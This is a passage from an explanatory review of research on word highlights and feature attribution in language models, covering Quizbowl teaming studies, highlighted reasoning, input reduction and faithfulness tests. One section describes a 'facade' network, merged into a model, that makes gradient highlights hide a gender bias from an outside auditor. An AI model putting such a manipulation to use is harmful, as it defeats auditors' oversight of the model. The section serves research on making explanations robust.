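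In development, Das and Provath's system often found the right subject but chose the wrong member of a closely related pair, such as Frodo and Bilbo, or Nick Carraway and Jay Gatsby. It did better on bonus questions, which give all the information at once. For those, it used a larger model, GPT-4.1, and got 89.1% of the parts right.

The contest provides little evidence about the strongest models of 2026, because it favoured cheap systems like this one. For example, when two systems buzz at the same word, the cheaper one gets to answer. The results do show that writers can still produce questions that are difficult for a small, inexpensive model.

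## Whether highlights help people judge an answer

In the contests described so far, people played against models. In 2019, Feng and Boyd-Graber put people and models on the same team to find out whether highlights help a person decide when the model is right.

### Playing Quizbowl with a computer teammate

The search engine updated its guesses after every four words of a question. Players who buzzed had eight seconds to enter an answer, which could be the computer's guess or their own. The screen could show three aids: a list of the computer's top ten guesses with their scores, highlights, and the evidence for the top guess. Switching each aid on or off gave eight combinations, including one with no aids. The program chose a combination at random for each question, favouring those the player had seen least, so the researchers could compare the same player with and without each aid.

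Feng and Boyd-Graber recruited 40 experts from an online Quizbowl forum and 40 novices from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. The experts competed against each other in real time, while the novices played alone. All 160 questions were new. The researchers removed players who had answered very few questions, which left 1,983 answers from 30 experts and 600 from 30 novices. Seven experts answered every question, but most novices stopped at the required 20.

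Comparing raw accuracy would mix up the effect of the aids with differences between players and between questions. The researchers therefore fitted a regression, which estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others fixed. In simplified form, it was

chance of a correct answer = baseline + player + question + aids + circumstances

Every player and every question has its own number, which is higher for strong players and easy questions. The circumstances are the buzz position and, for experts, the number of opponents and the accuracy of the best one. Each combination of aids also has its own number, so two aids together can have a larger or smaller effect than the sum of their separate effects. For example, if guesses alone add 0.02 to the chance of a correct answer, evidence alone adds 0.06, and the two together add 0.05, their combined effect is 0.03 less than the sum.

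The most helpful single aid was highlights for experts and evidence for novices. Experts gained more from having both, but novices did not, and guesses and evidence together helped novices less than the sum of their separate effects. Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest that novices had too much to read. Highlights appear in the question, while evidence makes players look away from it, and experts probably know when it is safe to do that. The aids made less difference to experts overall, perhaps because experts were more confident in their own answers.

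Players who had only highlights could see which words had influenced the computer's guess but not the guess itself, so the highlights can't have helped them by supplying or supporting an answer. They may have helped by drawing attention to the most distinctive clues. The regression holds the buzz position fixed, so if an aid makes players buzz sooner, with fewer clues, the regression doesn't measure any accuracy they lose as a result.

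### Buzzing sooner

The aids made players buzz sooner, and highlights had the largest effect among both novices and experts. Novices buzzed much later than experts without help but at about the same point with it, although they were still less accurate. Novices gave more correct answers early in the question, but they also buzzed early on wrong guesses, which experts tended to ignore. Feng and Boyd-Graber conclude that the novices trusted the computer too readily.

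The question about *Civil Disobedience* and the poll tax is the best example of the aids helping players. Twelve experts answered it, eight of them correctly. The three who saw the passage about Thoreau all answered correctly before the halfway point, whereas nobody without the passage answered correctly until after 72% of the question. The matching colours let a player quickly confirm that the question and the passage described the same event.

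The aids worked badly on a question about a man whose book first appeared with a preface by Andreas Osiander, titled "Ad Lectorem". The computer correctly guessed Copernicus and, as evidence, showed a passage stating that the preface to his book "was not actually by him". The words "book", "preface" and "Ad Lectorem" were coloured in both the question and the evidence. The passage supports the guess, since Osiander wrote the preface according to the question. But three experts rejected the guess and gave a different answer, which Feng and Boyd-Graber blame on the confusing "not". The highlights showed which words the question and evidence shared, but the players still had to work out how the sentences were related.

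The program assigned the aids at random, so it is reasonable to conclude that showing them changed how people played. But the experiment can't show how much attention players paid to each aid, and Feng and Boyd-Graber suggest using an eye tracker to find out.

### Choosing what to show to whom

If experts and novices benefit from different aids, a program could learn what to show each player. *Learning to Explain Selectively* (Feng and Boyd-Graber, 2022) tested this with a neural model in place of the search engine. The model's top guess was now always visible. The program could add a list of alternative guesses, evidence, highlights in the question, highlights in the evidence, and an "autopilot" that turned the guess red when the computer would have buzzed. This gave 20 possible combinations.

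Before each question, the program predicted how well the player would do with each combination, based on the player's record, the model's confidence and the amount of highlighted text. It treated the choice as a bandit problem and tried to maximise a score that rewarded early correct answers. A correct answer halfway through a question earned 0.3 points, and one at the end earned 0.05.

Twenty experts played a live tournament of 144 questions, and 20 crowdworkers answered 60 questions each on their own. Experts who saw the aids the program selected scored higher than those who saw every aid, and higher than the computer playing alone. Crowdworkers who saw the selected aids did only slightly better than those who saw every aid, and about as well as the computer.

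For experts, the program eventually ranked question highlights first, evidence second and the list of alternatives third. This matches the 2019 ranking, but the program took about 60 questions to reach it and had initially ranked the list first. Crowdworkers answered only 60 questions, so the program had little time to learn what suited them. The groups were also so small, with 20 players divided among four or five conditions, that one unusually good player could have changed the result.

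### When the highlighted answer is wrong

Quizbowl players decide both when to answer and whether to trust the computer. In *HoT*, Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues (2025) isolated the second decision by showing people a finished answer and asking whether it was correct.

In HoT ("highlighted chain of thought"), the model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes out its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. A program turns the tags into colours. One puzzle describes a pair of "permanently infertile" lions and asks how many pairs there will be after 13 months if every fertile pair produces another pair each month. A small model trained on highlighted answers marked the word "infertile" and answered one pair, while the same model trained on ordinary answers calculated 8,192. The model generates these highlights as part of its answer, and they are not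 importance scores, so they may not show which facts it actually used.

In the user study, 63 students each checked ten answers to arithmetic or reading-comprehension questions, with at most two minutes for each. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw only highlighted answers, and the other saw the same answers and reasoning without highlights.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
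|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
| Students' accuracy when the model was right | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Students' accuracy when the model was wrong | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Highlights saved students about a quarter of their time but made them worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. With highlights, students accepted 84% of right answers, up from 79%, and 45% of wrong answers, up from 28%. Results varied a lot within each group, and a rough calculation suggests that the rise for right answers could easily be due to chance, while the rise for wrong answers probably isn't.

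Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. By the figures in the table, this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. If a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, highlights would lead people to accept about 51 more of the right answers and 17 more of the wrong ones, raising their accuracy from 78% to 82%. But someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be right 90% of the time. People check answers to catch the 100 wrong ones, and highlights make them miss more of these. Nguyen and colleagues warn that users should treat highlights as a tool for inspection and not as proof.

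### Reading the evidence or reading an explanation

Studies of other kinds of help show a similar trade-off between speed and catching errors. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check details that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were wrong. One group had the whole article, another had the three paragraphs that a BM25 search ranked highest, and a third had an explanation written by a language model. The last column of the table is estimated from the accuracy and acceptance rates.

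| Help provided | Time per correct judgment | Accuracy | Answers accepted | Wrong answers caught (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 71.5% | 74% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 64.7% | 81% |
| Written explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 86.5% | 40% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be due to chance, but people made very different kinds of mistakes depending on what they read. Readers of explanations accepted nearly every right answer and more than half of the wrong ones. Readers of paragraphs were more likely to reject a right answer, perhaps because the paragraphs didn't always contain enough information to confirm it. For answers that were lists or summaries, people judged more accurately with the whole article than with an explanation.

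The study was a harsh test of explanations. Irons and colleagues told the language model to justify each answer, including the wrong ones, although it sometimes objected. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, so people who believed this had good reason to trust the explanations.

However, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found the same pattern without asking the model to defend wrong answers. Eighty crowdworkers judged whether claims based on Wikipedia were true. Those who read ChatGPT's explanations were about as accurate as those who read ten retrieved passages (74% and 73%), but took about one minute per claim instead of two and a half. When ChatGPT's explanation reached the wrong conclusion, however, its readers were right only 35% of the time, compared with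 54% for readers of passages and 49% for people with no help. Some participants said that quotes from the passages made the explanations convincing, even when the quotes or the reasoning were wrong.

People may rely less on explanations when they can easily check them. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people assess an AI's verdicts on eight claims, half of which the AI had judged wrongly. Two evidence documents were always one click away in the same window. One group saw only the verdict and a percentage for the AI's certainty. A second group also saw an explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the AI was certain or uncertain, which pointed to agreements and conflicts in the text.

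Participants said they used the evidence in 67.8% of their decisions, more than any other source. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, and only three people never opened any. In earlier studies, people clicked on links to outside pages only 10% to 28% of the time. Participants in the new study accepted the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong, and the type of explanation made no clear difference to either figure.

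The results probably differ from those of Irons and colleagues because everyone in Warren and colleagues' fact-checking study could read the documents, while Irons and colleagues' explanation group couldn't open the article. Si and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong explanations when they were shown passages as well, although showing both was no better than showing passages alone. But Warren and colleagues had no group without evidence, so they couldn't measure how much the documents improved people's decisions. Their participants could also choose to "do more research" instead of judging the claim, which made it easy to be cautious.

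### What a highlight lets a reader check

A highlight adds no information to the text, so it can help someone catch an error only by directing them to something they can check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, studied this problem for the reasoning that models write alongside their answers. They measured how well a reader judges answers, giving equal weight to four groups: right and wrong answers, each split by whether the reader would judge them correctly without the reasoning. As with balanced accuracy, a reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5.

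Most of the readers in these tests were language models used in place of people. Rewording the reasoning, or adding phrases that expressed the right degree of confidence, did not help them catch errors. New information did help, such as inconsistencies between several of the model's attempts at the same problem. In a small test on 40 competition mathematics problems, 19 students judged 83.6% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning.

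Some highlights make errors easier to spot. The explanations in *QED* (Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues, 2020) connect a phrase in the question to the phrase in the passage that refers to the same thing. In a large user study, they made untrained people significantly better at spotting a strong model's mistakes. Suppose a question asks about Puccini's opera set in Nagasaki and the model answers from a sentence about his opera set in Rome. A highlight that pairs "Nagasaki" with "Rome" would show the reader that the model used a sentence about the wrong opera.

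Highlighted chain of thought also connects two texts, but here the colours show that the model took a fact from the question. The model can copy that fact correctly and still reason wrongly. If a problem mentions 3 boxes of 4 pens and the model writes "3 + 4 = 7", both numbers will have matching colours, and a hurried student might take this as a sign that the calculation is correct too. Nguyen and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it would explain why students became faster but worse at catching errors.

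### What experts do differently

Experts can also check an answer against what they already know. In the tournaments run by Gor and colleagues, teams of experienced players answered three-part bonus questions with two AI teammates. The players first agreed on their own answer, then saw each AI's answer, confidence and written explanation before deciding on a final answer. Over 1,440 decisions, the players' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always choosing the better of the two AI answers would have given 77.6%.

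These experts rarely trusted the AI too much. They replaced a correct answer with a wrong AI answer in only 1.7% of the cases where this could have happened, and failed to adopt a correct AI answer in 3.9% of the cases where their own was wrong. Besides their knowledge, having to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's may have protected them. The students who checked highlighted reasoning, by contrast, saw the model's answer from the start.

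Committing first has a drawback, however. When one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer and the other AI had the right one, the team failed to switch 64.5% of the time. The strongest teams were especially prone to this mistake.

The explanations in these tournaments contained no coloured words, but many quoted the question, which, like highlighting, shows readers which clues the model supposedly used. Explanations that cited specific clues helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, a team's own answer matched that of an AI with 95% confidence, but the players switched to the other AI's correct answer, which had 80% confidence, because they trusted its citation more.

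Quotes could also mislead the players. Whether an explanation included quotes was one of the best predictors of whether a team would trust it, but not of whether the AI was right. Correctness depended more on whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question and its reasoning was coherent. Only whether the explanation was based on evidence strongly predicted both trust and correctness. These are correlations, so they don't prove that better citations would improve people's decisions.

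The experts also improved with practice. When their two AI teammates disagreed, teams chose the right one 27.1% of the time in the early rounds and 75.0% later. So some of what looks like expertise may be experience with a particular model. Most of the novices in the 2019 study stopped after 20 questions, and the aids on their screens kept changing, so they had little chance to learn when the computer was likely to be wrong.

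## How highlights can mislead

Highlights can mislead even a careful reader, because importance scores may not mean what they seem to. Feng and colleagues showed this in 2018 by studying the words that highlights leave uncoloured. If those words are unimportant, deleting them should leave a shorter question that still makes sense.

### Deleting the unimportant words

Their procedure, input reduction, works as follows:

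1. Calculate an importance score for every word in the question.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on the shortened question. If the answer is exactly the same, return to step 1 and calculate new scores.
4. If the answer has changed, put the last word back and stop.

Feng and colleagues used gradient scores, which selected the same words for deletion as leave-one-out. They tested a question-answering model on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and shortened only the questions. In one passage, the Panthers used the San Jose State practice facility and the Broncos practised at Stanford University. The table shows what happened to a question about this passage. The model gives separate probabilities for where the answer starts and ends, and their product is the probability of the whole answer.

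| Question | Start | End | Whole answer | Word deleted next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.80 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.81 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.80 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.82 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | the |
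| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Where |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 | |

The model answered "Stanford University" every time. The first deletion removed the team's name, so a person could no longer answer the question, yet the model became slightly more confident. Its confidence fell sharply only when "Where" was deleted.

On average, SQuAD questions shrank to 2.27 words without changing the model's answer. To find the shortest versions, the researchers also let the procedure delete any of the five lowest-scoring words and followed several shortened versions at once.

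They then took 200 questions that the model had answered correctly and gave crowdworkers either the original or the reduced versions. People scored 80.58 F1 on the originals and 31.72 on the reduced questions. F1 gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The model still got all of the reduced questions right, since the procedure never accepts a deletion that changes the answer. When other workers compared each reduced question with a version cut to the same length by deleting random words, they preferred the reduced version only 53.7% of the time.

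The results were similar for questions about images, which shrank to 2.30 words. People's accuracy on these fell from 76.1% to 40.6%.

### A word's score can collapse

Another SQuAD question was "What company won free advertisement due to QuickBooks contest?" The procedure first deleted "contest". Of the remaining words, "advertisement" was then the most important and "QuickBooks" the least, so the procedure deleted "QuickBooks". That made "advertisement" the least important word, and the procedure deleted it next.

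Some made-up probabilities show how this can happen:

| | With "advertisement" | Without "advertisement" | Score of "advertisement" |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "QuickBooks" | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Without "QuickBooks" | 0.88 | 0.89 | −0.01 |

Deleting "QuickBooks" from the full question lowers the probability by only 0.02, so the word looks unimportant. But the deletion also lowers the score of "advertisement" by 0.41. In a search engine, the two scores in the last column would be equal. A small edit to the question can rearrange a neural model's highlights without changing its answer. Feng and colleagues call this second-order sensitivity, because the scores themselves are sensitive to the edit.

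A highlight applies only to the exact wording the model received. A question writer who makes one edit and then keeps using the old highlights may be changing words that no longer drive the model's answer. Recalculating the highlights after every edit, as Wallace and colleagues' tool did, avoids this problem.

### What the short questions prove

Feng and colleagues blame the model more than the scoring method. The low score for "Broncos" was accurate because the model hardly used the word, even though it identified the team. Training rewarded high probabilities for correct answers, but not low confidence on questions that make no sense. Stopping training earlier would not have fixed this fault, because input reduction gave similar results on copies of the model saved at earlier stages.

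A critic can reply that "did practice Super?" is unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response to it may reveal little about how it handled the original question. The simplest form of this objection is that nobody can tell whether the missing information or the strangeness of the input changed the model's confidence. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this form in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, pointing out that for a given trained model, the deletion caused the change either way.

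But Hase and colleagues think a different version of the objection is correct. When a model gets an input unlike its training data, its response depends partly on accidents such as the random numbers it started from. Suppose a model learns to label single words as positive or negative, and we score each word by replacing it with a mask token. The model never saw that token in training, so its prediction for the token is arbitrary, yet that prediction affects every score. Hase and colleagues argue that people expect highlights to show what a model learned from its data, so highlights that depend on such accidents mislead them.

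This objection is strongest for the last few lines of a reduction. It is weaker for the first step, which removes the team's name, because "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl?" is still fairly close to an ordinary question.

Longpre, Lu and DuBois (2020), in *On the Transferability of Minimal Prediction Preserving Inputs in Question Answering*, provide evidence on both explanations. They repeated input reduction with BERT and XLNet, which learn from large amounts of general text before they learn to answer questions. The confidence of such models tends to be more accurate, so if overconfidence were the main cause, their reduced questions should be longer. But they were about as short as before:

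| Question set | Average length (tokens) | Reduced with BERT | Reduced with XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 11.54 | 2.32 | 2.65 |
| HotpotQA | 18.96 | 2.07 | 2.55 |
| Natural Questions | 9.17 | 1.22 | 1.26 |
| SearchQA | 17.43 | 1.81 | 1.05 |

Longpre and colleagues report finding no evidence for the overconfidence explanation. That is a little too strong, because on SQuAD, BERT was more confident about the reduced question than the original in 85% of cases. Pretraining evidently did not eliminate overconfidence on this kind of input.

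Chance does not fully explain the results either. When the researchers retrained the same model from different random starting points, the reduced questions overlapped by 57% on average, compared with 14% for questions shortened at random. The leftover words also helped other models. Models trained on one question set did much better on another set's reduced questions than on randomly shortened ones, and the improvement closed 46.6% of the gap to their performance on full questions. So the leftover words seem to carry some information that models can use but people mostly can't.

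For 40% of the SQuAD questions, input reduction deleted every word, and the model still chose the same answer from the passage alone. Perhaps these passages contained only one obvious thing to ask about. Even if the model can manage without the deleted words, it may have used them when they were present. For example, if a question has redundant clues, input reduction can delete all but one.

### Training a model to be unsure

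Feng and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training the model further on its own reduced questions. The new training maximised

Σ log f(*y* | *x*) + λ Σ H(f(*y* | *x̃*))

The first sum covers ordinary questions *x* and rewards a high probability for the correct answer *y*. The second covers reduced questions *x̃* and rewards uncertainty, measured by the entropy H = −Σ *p* log *p*. With four possible answers, entropy is 1.39 if all are equally likely and 0.17 if one has a probability of 0.97 and the others 0.01 each. The weight of the second sum is λ, which is 0.001 for SQuAD.

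| SQuAD | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Model's accuracy on full questions | 77.41 | 78.03 |
| Average length of reduced questions (words) | 2.27 | 4.97 |
| People's F1 on reduced questions | 31.72 | 51.61 |
| People preferred the reduced question to a random one | 53.70% | 62.75% |

Before the extra training, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. After the training, the question shrank to "spend Astor money on?", and the model's confidence was 0.52. The choice of training examples mattered, because training on questions shortened at random to the same lengths brought no improvement.

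Still, the benefit was modest. People continued to score far lower on reduced questions than on full ones, and reduced questions about images grew only from 2.30 to 2.87 words. When Longpre and colleagues tried a simplified version of the remedy, F1 on 12 unfamiliar question sets fell slightly, by 2.7 points on average, with large differences between sets.

Hase and colleagues propose nearly the opposite approach. They train the model to predict the original label from copies of its training texts with 50% to 95% of the words removed at random. This makes shortened texts familiar to the model, so scores based on deletion should depend less on accidents of training. The method lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points on six datasets. It is the better choice for scoring words by deleting them, but Feng and colleagues' training is better for making the model's confidence fall when a question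 lacks information. Neither method can explain an answer the original model has already given, because both produce a different model.

### Current language models

No one seems to have repeated the 2018 experiment exactly on current large language models, but several related experiments suggest that these models can also do without much of their input. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes a method that shortens prompts containing worked examples while preserving the content of the output. On average it removed 65% of the characters, and as much as 87% with Llama-3.3-70B. Much of the deleted text was probably padding around the examples, so this result is less surprising than a model answering the one-word question "did".

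The effect of removing low-scoring tokens depends on the task. In one *FrugalPrompt* (2025) test of a commercial model, removing the lowest-scoring 20% of tokens lowered question-answering accuracy only from 77.9% to 75.3%, but reduced success on reasoning problems from 77.2% to 49.8%. Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt (2026), in *CAVEWOMAN*, found that eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost accuracy as questions were cut to keywords and then to nouns and numbers. This doesn't contradict the findings on input reduction, because their filters removed whole classes of words regardless of importance.

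Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, studied a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They removed every noun and measured how much of each model's advantage over random guessing remained. Seven language models, all answering without reasoning first, kept 36% to 70% of that advantage on an older dataset but 14% to 29% on one designed to avoid giveaway wording. On this task, models can often answer correctly using clues that the dataset's writers left by accident, such as "not" in a contradiction. Removing nouns also pushed some models towards a default answer. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of the items without nouns, up from 52% with the nouns included. This supports the critic's point that a strange input can change an answer for reasons other than the missing information.

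Seemingly trivial words can also matter. In *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?*, Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026) deleted single words from the reasoning of four models and looked for deletions that changed the most likely next word. In one case, deleting "and" lowered the probability of "complete" from 14.4% to 8.5%, which put "significant" ahead at 12.1%. When asked about such words, the models answered that 11% to 80% of them had no influence, depending on the model and dataset. People agreed that 87% of a sample of these supposedly uninfluential words were superfluous to the reasoning. Many of the changes may be as narrow as in the example, but a faithful highlight would still have to include the "and".

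### Changing the gradients but not the answers

A developer can also make highlights misleading on purpose. Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, imagine a company that wants to hide a model's bias from an outside auditor. They trained a small second network, the "facade", and added its output to that of the original model:

combined output = original output + facade output

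After training, the facade's output was nearly the same for every possible answer, so it hardly affected which answer scored highest. But its gradients were very large for words the developer chose, such as the first word of the input or common words like "the" and "of".

A function can have a tiny output and a large gradient. For example, g(*x*) = 0.001 × sin(10,000*x*) stays between −0.001 and 0.001, but its slope at *x* = 0 is 10. Adding it to a model would barely change the output but could completely change the gradient score. To hide the facade network, the researchers merged it with the original one layer by layer, so the result had the size and structure of a standard larger version of BERT.

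The combined model gave the same predictions as the original for 99% of film reviews. On SQuAD, its accuracy stayed at 77.0% with the facade that targeted the first word and fell to 73.4% with the one that targeted common words. The table shows how often the first word had the highest score before and after the researchers added the first-word facade.

| Task | Gradient score, before | Gradient score, after | Integrated gradients, before | Integrated gradients, after |
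|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8.3% | 99.5% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.6% | 98.3% | 0.3% | 2.5% |
| SQuAD questions | 0.5% | 49.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |

The manipulation worked less well for question answering, but the first word of the question still ranked highest about half the time. Integrated gradients hardly changed, because the rises and falls of a ripple like g(*x*) nearly cancel out along the path from the baseline. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original film-review model to have small gradients, the first word ranked highest under integrated gradients 47.8% of the time.

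In another test, the researchers trained a model to tell surgeons from physicians by their biographies, using data chosen to make it rely on gender. The manipulation lowered the gradient scores of words such as "he" and "her" from 15% above the average word's score to 56% below it. An auditor who looked only at gradient highlights might have concluded that the model relied little on gender. Under integrated gradients, the same words still scored well above average.

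This trick doesn't affect methods that only delete words and observe the output, such as leave-one-out and LIME, although other researchers have found ways to fool LIME. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend checking a model with several very different methods. Their experiment shows that a dishonest developer could make a model's gradients this misleading, not that the gradients of ordinary models are.

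### A limit that no one has to engineer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some popular scores can't reliably answer certain questions even about an honest model. Their theorem covers every method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline (or from the average output, if there are several baselines).
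- **Linearity:** if the model simply adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score that its own function would get alone.

Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the input in question can vary continuously around its present value, and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. Its second assumption is that the possible models include ones that behave in any given way within that range and are piecewise linear outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this second assumption.

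Now take any two ways in which the output might respond to changes in one input within the range, such as rising and falling. Someone sees only the scores and has to say which is true of the model. Let specificity be the chance of being right about a model of the first kind, and sensitivity the chance of being right about a model of the second kind, in each case for the least favourable model. Then

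specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

Four models that each take a single input show why. The baseline is 0 and the real input is *x* = 2. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its score to equal the model's output at 2 minus its output at 0.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Score | Effect of raising *x* slightly above 2 |
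|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*/2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output rises |
| 2*x* up to *x* = 1, then 3 − *x* | 0 | 1 | 1 | Output falls |
| *x* up to *x* = 1, then 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No change |
| 1 − *x* up to *x* = 1, then *x* − 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Output rises |

The first three models have the same score but respond in three different ways. The third is the levelled-off function that the gradient score fails on. The last model has a score of zero, although its output does respond to the input. The score depends on what happens between 0 and 2, but someone asking about small changes needs to know what happens near 2.

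The theorem therefore rules out two common uses of these scores, unless the user knows more about the model. A positive score does not show that increasing an input would increase the output, so a rejected loan applicant can't use it to decide whether to raise or lower a figure on the form. A score of zero also does not show that the model ignores an input, such as a watermark on an X-ray.

The theorem concerns the least favourable models, so real ones might be easier to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on five sets of tabular data and three sets of images. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. The researchers did not test text.

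Highlighting methods still have several valid uses. Plain gradients correctly show whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change, and all the usual methods are exact for a linear model. The scores also add up to the total change from the baseline. For other questions, one can run the model on many changed versions of the input, which is reliable but can take a lot of computation. In one of the paper's examples, checking whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark takes about 20,000 runs.

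*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when a model is trained on strongly correlated inputs, no ranking of those inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once.

The theorem does not directly apply to deleting a word from a text, because deletion moves the input to something like the baseline instead of changing it slightly. Redundant clues can still make the scores misleading for deletions. Replacing a word is closer to the situation in the theorem. When a Quizbowl writer changes "molecules" to "species", the integrated-gradients score for "molecules" compares that word with a vector of zeros, so it contains no information about "species". The highlight can help the writer choose which word to replace, but the writer has to run the model again to find out whether the replacement works.

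## Testing whether highlights match what the model relies on

A highlight can look sensible and still be wrong, so researchers need tests that don't depend on how it looks. Most tests change the text and check whether the model responds as it would if the highlight were correct.

### Deleting the highlighted words, or everything else

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced a collection of seven datasets for testing highlights, along with two measures that later researchers have widely adopted. Let f(*y* | *x*) be the probability of the model's answer *y* given the full text *x*, and let *h* be the highlighted words. Then

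comprehensiveness = f(*y* | *x*) − f(*y* | *x* without *h*)

sufficiency = f(*y* | *x*) − f(*y* | *h* alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because the answer depends on the highlighted words. It also has low sufficiency, because the model can answer from those words alone. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a low number means the words are sufficient.

Suppose a model answers *Madama Butterfly* to the question "Which Puccini opera is set in Nagasaki?", with probability 0.90. The table uses made-up probabilities to compare a good highlight with a bad one.

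| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Puccini" and "Nagasaki" | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| "Which" and "is" | 0.88 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.86 |

The two measures detect different faults. Comprehensiveness can show that a highlight has left out a redundant clue, even when sufficiency is ideal. Suppose a question contains both the aria and the heroine's name, and the model gives its answer a probability of 0.95 with either or both clues and 0.02 with neither. A highlight that marks only the aria has an ideal sufficiency of 0, but its comprehensiveness is also 0 because the model can still use the name. Marking both clues raises comprehensiveness to 0.93.

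Importance scores have no built-in cut-off between highlighted words and the rest. DeYoung and colleagues therefore deleted the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens in turn and averaged the results. On MultiRC, a set of questions that require information from several sentences, comprehensiveness was 0.213 for LIME, 0.077 for gradients, 0.036 for attention and 0.029 for random scores.

They also compared the highlights with evidence marked by people. On BoolQ, which has yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, attention matched the human markings far better than LIME did (0.525 against 0.073, where 1 is a perfect match). But attention scored lower on comprehensiveness (0.010 against 0.028), so its highlights were more plausible but apparently less faithful. The BoolQ model was weak and both comprehensiveness scores were tiny, but LIME also had the higher score on MultiRC.

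LIME has an advantage in these tests because it calculates its scores by deleting words, as the tests do. Deletion also makes the input unnatural, so the answer's probability may fall partly because of the strange wording. Comparing the result with random deletions of the same size helps somewhat, since those also produce strange text, but removing a name may disturb a sentence differently from removing "the".

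### Keeping the same amount of text

Huang and Chan examined "soft" versions of the two tests, which avoid choosing a cut-off by erasing words at random. To erase a word, the test replaces its vector with zeros. In the soft sufficiency test, a word's importance score is its chance of surviving, so a word with a score of 0.9 survives nine times out of ten. The result is

soft sufficiency = (D₀ − D) / D₀

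where D is the distance between the model's output probabilities before and after the erasures, and D₀ is the distance when every word is gone. Negative results count as zero. If D₀ is 0.8 and D is 0.2, soft sufficiency is 0.75. Here, unlike in the original test, higher is better. The soft comprehensiveness test uses each score as the chance of erasing the word and divides the resulting distance by D₀.

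The sufficiency test is flawed because a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more text and therefore does better. With Llama-3.1-8B on long film reviews, random scores kept an average of 80 tokens and achieved a soft sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept an average of 18 and achieved 0.089. Only Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, did better than random scores, achieving 0.138 with an average of 62 tokens.

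Their remedy is to adjust each method's scores until all methods keep the same share of the text. They raise every score *s* to a power α, chosen so that

(*s*₁^α + *s*₂^α + … + *s*ₘ^α) / *m* = π

where *m* is the number of tokens and π is the target share. Suppose method A gives four words scores of 0.81, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.04, and method B gives them 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The order is the same, but A keeps 1.3 words on average and B keeps 2. For a target of one half, B needs no adjustment, while A needs α = ½. Taking the square roots of A's scores gives exactly B's scores, so the two methods now tie.

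Huang and Chan used 19 targets, from 5% to 95%, and summarised the results in one number. The control changed the ranking a lot. In the sufficiency test on the long film reviews, random scores fell from second place to last. Random scores also had the lowest average over five datasets with each of three models: Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B and Mistral 7B. No method led consistently, and Grad-ELLM's average never ranked higher than fifth.

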